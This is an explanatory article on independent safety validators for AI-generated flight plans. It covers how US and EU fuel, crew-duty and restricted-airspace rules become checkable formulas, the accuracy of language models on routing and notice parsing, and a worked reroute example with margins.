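# Safety validators for AI planning systems in aviation and other transport

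## AI planners, hard constraints and independent checks

A safety validator is a program that checks plans produced by another program, which in transport may now be an AI system. If the AI system proposes a new route for an aircraft in flight, for example, the validator checks the route against limits that no route may break, such as minimum fuel on landing, maximum crew hours and airspace closures. The validator accepts the plan, rejects it, or reports that it cannot decide. Railways, shipping, drones and road vehicles can use the same arrangement. Aviation offers the clearest examples because regulators have defined its limits in detail and computers already check flight plans before departure.

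### Who plans a flight and who may change it

At a US airline, a flight plan begins with a dispatcher on the ground, who picks the route after weighing weather, wind, traffic and closed airspace. Dispatchers guide most of Alaska Airlines' roughly 1,500 daily flights (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*). The dispatcher submits the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, and the pilot eventually receives a cleared version, according to Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*.

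Under the FAA's *§ 121.533 Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the dispatcher and captain are jointly responsible for preflight planning, any delay and the release of the flight. Both sign the release, and under the eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* (1996) they may sign only if both "believe that the flight can be made with safety". (The eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations.) The dispatcher then follows the flight and can cancel it or redispatch it (send it on under a new plan). During the flight, the captain has final authority. The FAA (2010) held in a legal interpretation that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's judgement, and may declare one alone only when the captain cannot be reached.

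Air traffic controllers manage the flights in a block of airspace, called a sector, regardless of airline. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) describes their job as keeping aircraft apart, putting them in sequence and handing them over to the next sector. Controllers change a plan by giving instructions, for example to climb, turn or slow down. Flow managers look further ahead and across whole regions. In Europe, EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that manages the air traffic network, balances demand for airspace against capacity. The FAA's Command Center does this in the United States. The FAA's June 2026 press release, *MODERN SKIES*, sets out plans to adjust schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart.

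AI planners have reached at least two of these desks. Flyways suggests routes to Alaska's dispatchers, and SMART suggests scheduling changes to flow managers. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that the FAA is extending SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres. A validator for a dispatcher's tool has to cover fuel and crew hours, while one for a controller's tool has to cover the distance between aircraft and return an answer in seconds.

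### Four kinds of planner

A planner here means any AI system that proposes a plan. The oldest kind is rule-based search, which tries a set of expert manoeuvres until one fits. It typically fails by choosing a standard manoeuvre that resolves the immediate conflict but creates a worse one further along, because the rules are based on the assumption that what usually works in a given geometry is safe.

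Numerical optimisation minimises a chosen quantity within mathematical limits. Kent and colleagues observe that optimisers often produce trajectories that meet every limit but look erratic to a controller and are awkward to put into standard radio phrases.

Learned systems get their behaviour from data or from trial and error in a simulator. Some only make predictions, such as where congestion will form, while others choose actions. Engineers usually train systems that choose actions in simplified environments, and cannot easily trace why a system chose a particular action. Some of these systems issue frequent, tiny corrections to heading and speed that no pilot could comfortably follow.

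The newest kind of planner is the language-model agent. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define it as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps the loop running. Unlike most planners of the other three kinds, it can take a request in ordinary English. But it can also make a more basic mistake than they do, by writing a fluent plan that breaks a limit. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of language models in drone operations, concludes that feasibility "cannot be inferred from linguistic plausibility alone" and that explicit optimisation and constraint models must produce or verify the assignment.

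*End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent* (Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on routing electric air taxis around Dallas–Fort Worth, with two, four or seven no-fly zones to avoid. A valid route had to meet three simple geometric rules: stay inside the permitted airspace, connect the right origin and destination, and cross no no-fly zone. Working alone, the models produced valid routes between 37.3% and 84.4% of the time. With a memory of earlier successful plans and a "coach" that reviewed routes, the best model reached 93.8%, so about one route in sixteen still broke at least one rule. Newer models may well do better, but the test left out fuel, weather and crew, which add more ways for a plan to go wrong.

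### Hard constraints, preferences and two ways to err

A plan is a proposed course of action specific enough to check, such as a route with times, altitudes, fuel and crew. "Go round the storm to the north" is too vague to check, so it is advice rather than a plan. A hard constraint is a limit that a plan must meet regardless of any benefit from breaking it, such as saving fuel. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a finite sequence of actions $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ and a hard constraint as a formula $\varphi$. The task is to give a yes-or-no answer to whether $\pi \models \varphi$, meaning that the plan satisfies the formula.

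A preference is anything that makes one lawful plan better than another, and preferences can be traded against each other. In the air-taxi experiment, Tabrizian and colleagues also ran A*, a classical shortest-path method. Its routes averaged 189.9 km, with 18.2 waypoints and a clearance of 1.91 km from the nearest no-fly zone. The language models' valid routes were a few kilometres longer, but had only four or five waypoints and average clearances between 3.55 and 5.25 km. All of these routes are lawful. Which one is better depends on what the operator wants, so a validator should not decide it.

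Working validators already exist for ordinary flight plans. In the European system, as shown in slides published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, a filed plan receives the reply ACK (acknowledged), REJ (rejected) or MAN (held for a person to deal with). An acknowledged plan is then marked acceptable or not acceptable. Some breaches can lead to either a rejection or a warning. According to *ENR 1.10 Flight Planning* (2026), official guidance from the Latvian air navigation provider LGS, if an aircraft lacks the required radio equipment, EUROCONTROL's system may reject the plan and give the reason, or acknowledge it and attach a remark that it does not comply. Designers of a validator have to decide which response is appropriate for each rule.

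A validator can make two kinds of error. A missed violation occurs when it accepts a plan that breaks a hard constraint, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects a plan that meets all of them. Either error is easy to eliminate on its own. For example, a validator that rejects every plan never misses a violation, but it is useless to an airline. A claim about one error rate therefore means little without the other rate.

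### Why checking is usually easier than planning

The case for a separate check rests on an asymmetry: testing a given plan usually takes far less work than finding a good one. European air traffic control provides a clean example. Euler, Maristany de las Casas and Borndörfer (2024), in *Logic-Constrained Shortest Paths for Flight Planning*, worked with about 20,000 real traffic flow restrictions, which are rules on how routes may combine. In one of their illustrations, an aircraft that enters Germany from Switzerland and is bound for the southern UK must leave the European mainland via Bruges. Write $a$ for entering from Switzerland, $b$ for heading to the southern UK and $c$ for leaving via Bruges. The rule is then

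$$\neg a \lor \neg b \lor c$$

and a finished route makes each letter true or false. A route with $a$ and $b$ true and $c$ false fails. The validator does this for every restriction, and the work grows only in step with the length of the rulebook.

Finding the cheapest route that satisfies the restrictions is harder than checking a given route. When two partial routes meet at a waypoint, shortest-path programs normally save work by keeping only the cheaper one. But suppose two partial routes from Croatia to the UK meet over Germany, a cheaper one through Switzerland and a more expensive one through Austria. If a restriction requires only the route through Switzerland to continue via Bruges, the route through Austria may cost less in the end, so the program has to keep both. With thousands of restrictions, the number of partial routes it has to keep can grow exponentially. Euler and colleagues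 show that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case. Their algorithm takes advantage of checking being easier. It finds the cheapest route while ignoring the restrictions, then checks that route against them. If the route fails, the algorithm splits the problem in two and tries again. Where restrictions are sparse, as over Australia, the first route often passes.

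The advantage depends on the plan being complete. Euler and colleagues allow a route to leave some variables open, and the check then has to search for values that satisfy the rules, which can itself be hard. For example, when a plan does not name an alternate airport to use if the destination closes, the validator has to search for a suitable one, which is part of planning.

Uncertain forecasts weaken the asymmetry further. A validator can use geometry alone to check whether a route crosses a closed zone, but whether two aircraft will stay apart for the next hour also depends on wind and on how fast the pilots respond. Kent and colleagues designed Agent Mallard, an experimental rule-based planner for air traffic control, to simulate each candidate manoeuvre before issuing it. The simulations run up to an hour ahead, with nominal conditions, with varied wind, with slow pilots, and with fifteen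 minutes of lost radio contact. So far they have tested the planner only in simplified scenarios. A pass means only that the plan held under the simulated conditions, which is a weaker assurance than the Bruges rule gives and takes far more computing.

A validator cannot fully check rules that depend on a person's judgement. No formula can determine whether two professionals "believe" a flight is safe. Section 121.533 makes the dispatcher responsible for cancelling or redispatching a flight that, "in his opinion", cannot continue safely. A validator can test the parts of such a judgement that someone has expressed as numbers. It should return "cannot decide" for the rest and leave the decision to a person.

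### What a validator is not

Most planners contain constraints of their own, which help but do not replace a validator, because a validator is a separate component. *Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports 800 runs of a language-model planner in which 85.63% of the routes were valid, and another 800 in which the model also checked its own answers and 95.38% were valid. The number of invalid routes fell from about 115 to 37, but the planner had checked and passed those 37. If the model misinterprets a constraint when it writes a route, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the route. Mallard's simulations and the optimiser's restriction test are also part of the planner, so a fault in the planner can disable them, however good they are.

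Combining the two layers' error rates may overstate the protection they give. If a validator missed one violation in a hundred, it would let through about one bad route in 800 from the planner without self-checking and fewer than one in 1,600 from the self-checking planner. This assumes that the 37 violations left after self-checking are no harder to catch than the 78 from the other planner. They may be harder, since a self-check presumably removes the obvious mistakes first.

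A validator checks a plan before execution, whereas a monitor compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, and raises an alarm or intervenes. *Soteria* (2026), a system for checking language-model agents, does both. In an example from airline ticketing, one rule requires a check called No-Flown before any booking is cancelled. A model wrote a cancellation plan in which no path included that check, and the system rejected the plan before running any of it. The system can't verify some other conditions in advance, such as the result of a computation the plan hands back to a language model, so it assumes they hold and tests them while the plan runs. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. This is a serious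 limit for a flight over an ocean, where a monitor could correctly detect low fuel but do so too late, with the nearest runway three hours away.

Human approvers and validators are easily confused because both can reject a plan. A dispatcher may reject a lawful plan for any good reason, including an unwritten one, whereas a validator may reject a plan only for a stated breach. The dispatcher's signature also does not show that anyone has recalculated the fuel.

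### What acceptance leaves open

An accepted plan complies with the validator's rules, given the data the validator holds, but it may still be unwise. For example, a plan might bring an aircraft to a single-runway airport with exactly the legal fuel reserve while thunderstorms build on every side. An experienced dispatcher would rightly load more fuel or choose another destination, but the validator's output would not indicate a need for either change because the plan meets the fuel rule.

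The validator also depends on correct inputs. If the aircraft's weight is wrong in the database, the fuel calculation will be wrong even if the code is correct. Dantas and colleagues make the same point about formal methods in general: a proof over an inaccurate model, or against a badly translated rule, gives false assurance. The traffic restrictions that Euler and colleagues used change every day, so a validator with no logic errors can still accept a route that became unlawful overnight if it uses yesterday's restrictions.

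## Writing reserves, duty limits and restricted zones as checkable rules

Each rule in a validator starts as a paragraph of law that somebody has to turn into a formula a program can evaluate. Most of the arithmetic is simple, but legislators wrote these paragraphs for dispatchers and pilots, who can use experience to fill gaps that a program cannot. Some terms have no numerical definition, and some numbers differ between airlines.

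### Fuel before departure

US and European regulators build the required fuel from much the same amounts. Taxi fuel is what the aircraft burns on the ground before take-off, and trip fuel takes it from there to the destination. Contingency fuel covers differences between forecast and reality, such as a stronger headwind. Alternate fuel takes the aircraft on to another airport if it cannot land at the first. The final reserve is what the plan must leave unburnt after all of that. If $F$ is the usable fuel on board at the gate, the plan passes when

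$$F \ge F_{\text{taxi}} + F_{\text{trip}} + F_{\text{cont}} + F_{\text{alt}} + F_{\text{res}}$$

The US figures below come from the eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, and the EU figures from OpenAirlines' *EASA Fuel Policy*, a software vendor's summary of the rules of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Flag operations are roughly a US airline's scheduled international flights.

| Amount | US domestic, § 121.639 | US flag operations by jet outside the 48 contiguous states, § 121.645(b) | EU basic scheme |
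|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | no separate term | no separate term | yes |
| Trip | yes | yes | yes |
| Contingency | no separate term | 10% of the trip time | 5% of trip fuel, or 5 minutes if that is more |
| Alternate | to the most distant one, where the law requires any | to the most distant one, where the law requires any | at least one alternate as a rule |
| Final reserve | 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption | 30 minutes at holding speed, 1,500 feet up | 30 minutes, 1,500 feet up |

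US flights still need taxi fuel, even though the US columns have no term for it. Section 121.639 bars anyone to "dispatch or take off" without the required fuel, so the same minimum applies at the gate and on the runway. A flight that leaves the gate with exactly the minimum will fall below it while taxiing. A validator that runs at dispatch therefore has to add an estimate for taxi fuel, and should run again if the runway queue grows.

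The 10% in § 121.645(b) is harder to code because it is a share of the flying time. The section gives no speed or fuel burn rate for converting that time into fuel, although it gives both a speed and an altitude for the final reserve. A programmer could use the average rate for the trip or the lower rate near the end, when the aircraft is lighter, but the two give different minimums. The airline should agree on one with the FAA and record it beside the formula.

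Section 121.647 adds four things that anyone computing fuel must consider: wind and other forecast weather, anticipated traffic delays, one instrument approach with a possible missed approach, and "any other conditions that may delay landing". No program can list every condition the last item covers, but a validator can require the dispatcher to enter a figure for expected delay, even if it is zero, and add it to the sum.

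Even the constants in the table can vary between airlines. The amounts in § 121.645(b) apply unless the FAA has authorised something else in the airline's operations specifications, a document that lists what the airline may do. The FAA can also require more fuel on a particular route. The validator should therefore read these numbers from a separate file for each airline instead of having them written into its code.

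Under EU rule CAT.OP.MPA.180, each airline writes its own fuel scheme, which its national authority must approve. North Macedonia CAA's *Fuel scheme checklist* (2025), which inspectors use to check compliance with that rule, requires three policies, covering planning and in-flight replanning, aerodrome selection, and in-flight fuel management. EASA provides for three levels of scheme, and an airline with a more robust management system can use a more efficient one. At the middle level, according to OpenAirlines, contingency fuel can fall to 3% of trip fuel, to 20 minutes' worth of trip fuel or to a statistical amount, but never below five minutes of holding. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-CAT* (2022) allows the 3% only if an en-route alternate is available. Whether a fuel load complies can therefore depend on the airline's scheme, even for the same aircraft and route.

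The statistical method needs data of an unusual kind. The UK kept the EU's rule numbers when it left, and UK CAA's *GM2 CAT.OP.MPA.181 Fuel or energy scheme* gives an example for flights of less than two hours:

$$F_{\text{cont}} = q_{0.99}(D) + 0.03\,F_{\text{trip}}$$

Here $D$ is the fuel that past flights burned beyond their plans, and $q_{0.99}(D)$ is the amount that would have covered this excess on 99% of those flights. To check this figure, a validator needs the airline's fuel records as well as the plan. UK CAA's *CAT.OP.MPA.181 Fuel scheme* (2024) also bases all fuel planning on consumption data from the individual aircraft, and permits the manufacturer's data only where the airline has none.

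Alternate fuel depends on whether the flight needs an alternate at all. Under § 121.619, a domestic flight on instrument rules does not need one if

$$\text{ceiling}(t) \ge 2{,}000\text{ ft} \;\wedge\; \text{visibility}(t) \ge 3\text{ miles}$$

for every time $t$ from one hour before the estimated arrival to one hour after it. The window moves with the plan. A reroute that adds 40 minutes may push the window into worse weather, and the flight then needs an alternate and the fuel to reach it. The section also requires a second alternate when the forecasts for the destination and the first alternate are "marginal", a word that it leaves undefined. Unless the airline has put numbers on "marginal", the validator should answer "cannot decide".

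Section 121.646 requires flights operating far from any diversion airport, under the rules known as ETOPS, to carry enough fuel to reach one after a loss of cabin pressure, an engine failure, or both together, whichever needs the most fuel. It assumes that the failure happens at "the most critical point". The airline has to calculate where that point is, so the validator must test points all along the route and use the highest fuel requirement. The validator then adds allowances for wind forecast errors, icing and engine wear, plus fuel for 15 minutes of holding.

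### Fuel after take-off

Section 121.639 applies to domestic flights at dispatch and take-off, and does not require them to land with 45 minutes of fuel. A validator that also applied it after take-off would reject flights lawfully burning part of their reserve while waiting to land.

The rules that apply in flight depend on what the new plan changes. If it changes the destination or an alternate, § 121.631 requires the flight to meet the dispatch rules again at the time of the amendment, including those on fuel, and someone must record the amendment. The validator can rerun the departure formula from the aircraft's present position. If the planner proposes only a longer route to the same airport, the US rules contain no equivalent formula. Section 121.627 forbids the captain to continue if, in the captain's or the dispatcher's opinion, the flight cannot finish safely. An airline that wants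 an automatic check on such reroutes has to set its own fuel minimum.

European rules are easier to code here. When an airline replans in flight, the 5% for contingency applies to the trip fuel for the rest of the flight, so the formula stays the same and only the inputs change. The captain must also be able to land safely with the final reserve intact. A crew with no room left for delay declares "minimum fuel", and a crew that expects to land with less than the reserve declares a fuel emergency. UK CAA's *GM1 CAT.OP.MPA.185 Fuel scheme* recommends that airlines record both declarations, and suggests noting the fuel on board every 30 minutes on short flights and every 60 minutes on long ones. Those intervals suit a log, but a validator that relied on them could check a reroute against a fuel reading an hour old, so it should request a new one.

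### Duty limits and the crew's history

The US limits on airline pilots' hours are in the FAA's *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements*, or Part 117. The limit that a delay or reroute usually threatens first is on the flight duty period, which runs from the time a pilot reports for duty until the aircraft parks after the last flight. For a crew without relief pilots, the check in hours is

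$$t_{\text{park}} - t_{\text{report}} \le B(s, n) - \tfrac{1}{2}u$$

where $B$ is a limit from a table, $s$ is the scheduled start time, $n$ is the number of flights that day, and $u$ is 1 if the pilot has not adjusted to the local time zone and 0 otherwise.

The duty limits in the eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* change in steps. A pilot who starts at 04:59 and makes one flight may be on duty for 10 hours, and one who starts at 05:00 may be on duty for 12. A pilot who starts at 06:30 has 13 hours for two flights but 12 for three. If a planner adds a refuelling stop to that two-flight day before departure, the day gets longer and the limit drops by an hour. An optimiser that considers only fuel would not account for either change.

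To apply the half-hour deduction, a validator needs some of the pilot's recent history. *FAR Part 117* defines a pilot as "acclimated" after 72 hours in a theater, meaning a broad region of longitude, or after 36 consecutive hours free from duty. For a pilot who is not acclimated, FAA (2024) bases the limit on local time in the theater where the pilot was last acclimated. A validator that uses the start time in the departure airport's local time may therefore look up the wrong row of the table.

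Other limits reach back much further. The eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* caps flight time at 100 hours in any 672 consecutive hours (28 days) and 1,000 hours in any 365 days. If $f_i$ is the period a pilot spent on flight $i$, the first of these is

$$\sum_i \big|\, f_i \cap [\,t-672,\ t\,] \,\big| \le 100 \quad \text{for every time } t$$

The limit must hold at every time $t$, but it is enough to test the moment each planned flight ends, because the total in the window can rise only while the pilot is flying. The same section limits flight duty periods to 60 hours in any 168 hours and 190 hours in any 672. Separately, § 117.11 limits a two-pilot crew to eight or nine hours of flying in one duty period, depending on when they report.

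Section 117.25 requires 10 hours of rest before each duty period and a break of at least 30 hours at some point in the preceding 168 hours. The same flight can therefore be allowed for one captain but not for another who flew more last week. The validator has to check each pilot separately and accept the plan only if all of them pass. It should check later duty periods too, since a late arrival tonight shortens the rest before tomorrow's first flight.

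The limits in Section 117.23 include flying for any airline, and an airline may not know what a pilot has flown for another. A timetable also can't show whether rest was adequate, because the 10-hour rest period must include an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep, which a slow hotel bus or a fire alarm can take away. Pilots must also affirm that they are fit to fly, which a record of hours cannot replace. Most airlines already check hours against the limits in dedicated crew-legality software, which a validator can query.

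The EU's rules, known as ORO.FTL, have the same structure with different details. The longest basic flight duty period is 13 hours, and this limit falls as flights are added. The rules cover cabin crew too, whereas Part 117 covers only pilots, so an EU check must include more people. The EU also limits total duty, including training and office work, to 60 hours in seven consecutive days, 110 in 14 and 190 in 28. The US counts only flight duty periods, and measures them over consecutive hours. Replacing a window of seven calendar days with a rolling 168-hour window would therefore sometimes change the result of a check.

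### Closed airspace in four dimensions

A restricted zone has a boundary on the map, a floor and ceiling, and a start and end time. Let $P$ be the area inside the boundary, $[h_1, h_2]$ the closed altitudes and $[t_1, t_2]$ the closed period. A route with times and altitudes gives the aircraft's position $x(t)$ and height $h(t)$ at each moment. The route violates the zone if

$$\exists\, t \in [t_1, t_2]: \quad x(t) \in P \;\wedge\; h_1 \le h(t) \le h_2$$

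A flight violates a restricted zone only if all the conditions hold at the same moment. Suppose a flight climbs through the closed altitudes between 14:00 and 14:05 and crosses the zone's boundary on the map at 14:10. By then it is above the zone's ceiling, but a program that checked map position and altitude separately would wrongly reject the plan.

The usual method checks the route one leg at a time. For each leg, the program calculates when the aircraft is over the zone and when it is within the closed altitudes. The plan fails if both are true at any moment while the closure is in effect. Checking only the waypoints is faster but unsafe, because a route can enter and leave a zone between two of them. Checking the position once a minute is better but still leaves gaps, because an aircraft at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles in a minute and could cross the corner of a small zone between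 checks.

Comparing altitudes measured from different references also causes errors. Airliners cruise at flight levels, which altimeters derive from a standard air pressure, so the true height of a flight level changes with the weather. The ceiling of a low restricted zone may be given in feet above sea level or above the ground. The validator has to convert all of these to one reference, and it needs a terrain map to convert heights above ground.

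Aircraft do not follow plans exactly, so designers usually enlarge the restricted zone. A lateral buffer moves the boundary outwards, a vertical buffer extends the floor and ceiling, and a time buffer starts the closure early and ends it late. The time buffer should be longer for zones farther along the route, because an arrival estimate four hours ahead is much less certain than one ten minutes ahead. Larger buffers reduce missed violations but increase false rejections. A validator should therefore store the legal boundary and the buffer separately, so that a dispatcher can see whether a rejected route enters closed airspace or only passes near it.

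### Getting closures out of notices to pilots

The intersection test needs coordinates and times, but many closures reach the airline as text. Aviation authorities publish temporary changes in short notices called NOTAMs, more than a million a year. *NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) reproduces one for Denver. Its coded fields give the period, the altitude range and a circle of five nautical miles around a point. The runway closure itself is in the free text, as "DEN RWY 17L/35R CLSD". For a closed area, the free text often contains the exact boundary.

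Even official machine-readable lists can leave details in prose that a program must interpret. The FAA (2026) publishes its temporary flight restrictions as structured data, with a number, type and state for each, but puts the dates in a descriptive sentence. One entry from May 2026, for Hillsboro, Oregon, ends in "UTC" (universal time), while another from the same day, for a VIP restriction in Anchorage, ends in "Local". A program that assumed universal time throughout would place the Anchorage closure eight hours too early.

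Language models read the notices much better than older software does, but not yet well enough to feed a validator unsupervised. In *Knots*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 12,347 notices from 2024 that two expert dispatchers had labelled. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of extracted values that were right with the share of true values that were found; 100 is perfect. On notices about airspace, pattern-matching rules scored 36.5, while the best model scored 68.5 with instructions alone and 77.4 with five worked examples. The same model reached 96.3 on notices about landing aids, which are shorter and more standardised. Airspace matters most for a zone check, and its top score was the lowest of the five categories.

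Asking a model to check its own doubtful answers helped in some categories, but it also spoiled some answers that had been right.

*NOTAM-Evolve*, by largely the same team, used a stricter test in which a single wrong field fails the whole notice. On notices about areas, pattern-matching passed 49.1% of the time, GPT-4o 85.1% and DeepSeek-R1 87.1%, so even the best model got at least one field wrong in about one notice in eight. The team also trained a small model that an airline could run on its own computers. It passed 83.6% of the time on runway notices, compared with 79.2% for DeepSeek-R1, but only 72.5% on area notices.

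All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, but some caution about aviation text in general is still justified. Brooker and Hughes (2026), in *Pre-Flight*, keep a running test of current models on 300 multiple-choice questions about aviation rules and operations, and report a "substantial and persistent gap" between the models' reliability and that of experts.

None of these scores separates the two errors that matter in a validator: missed violations, which occur when the model overlooks a closure, and false rejections, which occur when it invents one. F1 and exact matching can penalise both equally. Some of the team's instructions lean towards safety. For example, *NOTAM-Evolve* required the model to treat a partly closed runway as fully closed. That would wrongly reject some plans, but a dispatcher can correct a false rejection before departure. An airline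 that wanted to use such a model would need to measure missed closures separately, and I know of no reason why the existing labelled notices could not be used for this.

Some closure notices omit information needed to apply them. One notice in *NOTAM-Evolve* closes Choiseul Bay airport in the Solomon Islands "to all operations" and names no runway. Software that extracts only what the text states would not mark the runway as closed. *NOTAM-Evolve* solves this by looking up the airport's runways in a database and giving them to the model along with the notice.

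The coded circle can limit the harm from misreading a notice's free text, because it should enclose the whole affected area. A route that stays well outside the circle, or outside the coded times, does not depend on the free text. For the remaining notices, the validator can compare a model's reading with the coded fields and send any disagreement to a dispatcher. Both checks depend on accurate coding, and Liu and colleagues found that authorities follow the international format inconsistently, so an airline should first measure how often the circle is wrong. Plain-English versions of the notices, which *Semantics-aware prompting for translating NOtices To AirMen* produced with six language models, would help the dispatcher review disagreements, but the validator still needs the coordinates.

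### Exceptions that need a person's authority

Some plans that break a limit are lawful because someone with the authority to allow them has done so. The clearest case is § 117.19, which lets the captain and the airline together extend the flight duty period by up to two hours if unforeseen circumstances arise before take-off. They may use an extension of more than 30 minutes only once before the pilot's next 30-hour break, and it may not take the pilot over the cumulative duty limits. After take-off, they may extend the period as far as necessary to land safely. In the EU, the captain decides after asking the crew how alert they are, and may normally extend the period by up to two hours.

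If $D$ is the planned duty period and $L$ the ordinary limit, the rule before take-off becomes

$$D \le L \;\vee\; (\,D \le L + 2 \;\wedge\; A \;\wedge\; H\,)$$

where $A$ means that the captain and the airline have both recorded their agreement, and $H$ means that the pilot's history permits the extension. The validator can work out $H$ for itself. It must never work out $A$, and it must not accept $A$ from the planner. Otherwise an optimiser would learn that the limit is really $L + 2$ and schedule up to it every day, although the law reserves those two hours for events that nobody foresaw. Until both people have agreed, the validator should reject the plan and report that an extension may be available.

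Closed airspace often works the same way. A temporary restriction may allow medical flights, or any flight with the controller's permission. The plan's data should record whether a flight is medical, but the permission has to come from the controller.

Under § 121.627, the captain may continue towards an airport even when the flight cannot be completed safely, if the captain believes there is no safer procedure. The law then treats the situation as an emergency. A validator should not be able to block the captain's decision, but it can still show which limits the flight will break.

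Airlines also set their own rules, which they can waive. AIN's *How Automated Flight Plan Validations Transform Operations*, an article sponsored by the software maker ForeFlight, describes an operator that adds fuel to every flight to Biggin Hill, near London, because aircraft there often have to hold. ForeFlight's software shows a warning when a plan breaks such a rule. A warning seems enough for a company preference but not for a legal minimum. Each rule should therefore have a label showing who made it and who, if anyone, may waive it.

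### Keeping the rule set current

The rules change at very different rates. The online copies of the US regulations show that Title 14, which contains all the aviation rules cited here, changed on 27 May, 6 July and 31 July 2026. But the domestic fuel rule, § 121.639, was last amended in 1995, and § 121.645 in 1996. If a validator raised an alarm at every change to the title, people would soon ignore the alarms, so tracking each section separately is more useful. Closures can change within the hour, so they belong in a data feed with an expiry time rather than in the rule set.

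Each rule needs a jurisdiction and dates of validity as well as a number, and the validator has to select the version in force on the date of the flight. CAT.OP.MPA.181, for example, exists in both EU and UK law, and each side can amend its version independently. Part of the UK guidance on statistical contingency fuel took effect only on 30 October 2025, so an airline checking a plan on 29 October for a flight on 31 October had to apply the text in force on 31 October.

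A program can also misread official texts. The online rulebook containing EASA's *CAT.OP.MPA.100 Use of air traffic services* also prints two versions of a paragraph on night helicopter flights, one after the other. They differ in a single cross-reference, and only a note in brackets shows that the first expired on 24 May 2024. Someone who knows the subject should check every new formula against the source text before it is used.

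Software teams already have the tools for most of this. They can store each formula beside the paragraph it came from, the name of the person who approved it, and sample plans that should pass or fail. When a rule changes, they can run last month's plans through the old and new versions and have a dispatcher examine every plan whose result differs. The validator should also save the rule versions, closures and crew records it used for each decision, so that the airline can repeat the check exactly if an investigator asks a year later why the validator accepted a route.

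## Checking one proposed reroute from start to finish

This section uses an invented flight with round numbers so that readers can redo the arithmetic. The jet is on a US domestic flight and burns 40 kg of fuel a minute throughout, although a real one would burn more in the climb and less later. It is due to take off at 17:50 with 8,600 kg of usable fuel. The filed route takes 130 minutes, and taxiing to the gate takes another 10. The flight needs 1,000 kg to reach its alternate airport and 1,800 kg for the 45-minute reserve. These figures already allow for forecast wind, traffic and a missed approach.

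Both pilots are acclimated. They reported for duty at 07:30 and are about to make their third and last flight of the day. The eCFR's duty table limits a crew that starts between 07:00 and 11:59 and makes three flights to 13 hours of duty, so they must park by 20:30.

At 17:15, with the aircraft still at the gate, a storm blocks the filed route and the planner proposes two alternatives. Route A goes around the storm and adds 18 minutes. Route B adds 12 minutes but crosses a restricted zone from 19:05 to 19:11, and the zone is closed until 19:30.

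### The checks and their results

Let $e$ be the extra flying time in minutes, $d$ any delay to take-off in minutes, and $f$ any added fuel in kilograms. Each check produces a margin, and the plan passes the check if the margin is zero or more:

$$m_{\text{fuel}} = (8{,}600 + f) - 40(130 + e) - 1{,}000 - 1{,}800 = 600 + f - 40e$$

$$m_{\text{duty}} = 20 - e - d$$

Route B would enter the zone 25 minutes before the closure ends, so it also has a zone margin, $m_{\text{zone}} = d - 25$. Any delay happens at the gate with the engines off, so it burns no fuel.

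The filed route has $e = d = f = 0$, so it passes with 600 kg and 20 minutes to spare. None of these checks covers storms, so the dispatcher has to rule out that route. The table gives the validator's record for the two proposals and for one modified version of each.

| Plan | Rule | Inputs | Margin | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | Fuel | 8,600 kg; 148 min flying | −120 kg | Fail | Needs 8,720 kg |
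| | Duty | Report 07:30; park 20:28 | +2 min | Pass | Limit is 20:30 |
| | Zone | Route; closure to 19:30 | none | Pass | Stays outside the zone |
| Route B | Fuel | 8,600 kg; 142 min flying | +120 kg | Pass | Needs 8,480 kg |
| | Duty | Report 07:30; park 20:22 | +8 min | Pass | Limit is 20:30 |
| | Zone | Inside 19:05–19:11 | −25 min | Fail | Closed until 19:30 |
| Route B, 30 min later | Fuel | 8,600 kg; 142 min flying | +120 kg | Pass | Needs 8,480 kg |
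| | Duty | Report 07:30; park 20:52 | −22 min | Fail | Limit is 20:30 |
| | Zone | Inside 19:35–19:41 | +5 min | Pass | Closure ended at 19:30 |
| Route A, 200 kg more fuel | Fuel | 8,800 kg; 148 min flying | +80 kg | Pass | Needs 8,720 kg |
| | Duty | Report 07:30; park 20:28 | +2 min | Pass | Limit is 20:30 |
| | Zone | Route; closure to 19:30 | none | Pass | Stays outside the zone |

The validator rejects any plan that fails a check, so it accepts only Route A with 200 kg more fuel. This result assumes the crew can load the fuel without delaying take-off. It also leaves out the fuel burned carrying the extra weight, which the 80 kg margin should easily cover.

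### What belongs in the record

The margin is the most useful column for a dispatcher acting on a rejection. "Duty limit exceeded" could mean by one minute or by three hours, but with a margin of "−22 min" the dispatcher knows how much time to cut from the plan.

EUROCONTROL's flight-plan system uses a similar format for errors. Its manual lists each error with a fixed code and message, the reason for it, and whether the system can ignore it. Fixed codes let an airline count how often each rule rejects a plan, which is difficult with free text.

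The record should also distinguish a plan that breaks a rule from one that the validator could not properly read, as the European system does with its two separate replies. *EUROCONTROL Network Manager Implementation of FF-ICE* (Lalor, 2026) describes the new international format for flight plans. Each flight's identifier stays the same when the airline updates the plan, so the format also includes a plan version. A validator's record needs both the identifier and the version, because otherwise someone could mistake acceptance of Route A with extra fuel for acceptance of Route A without it.

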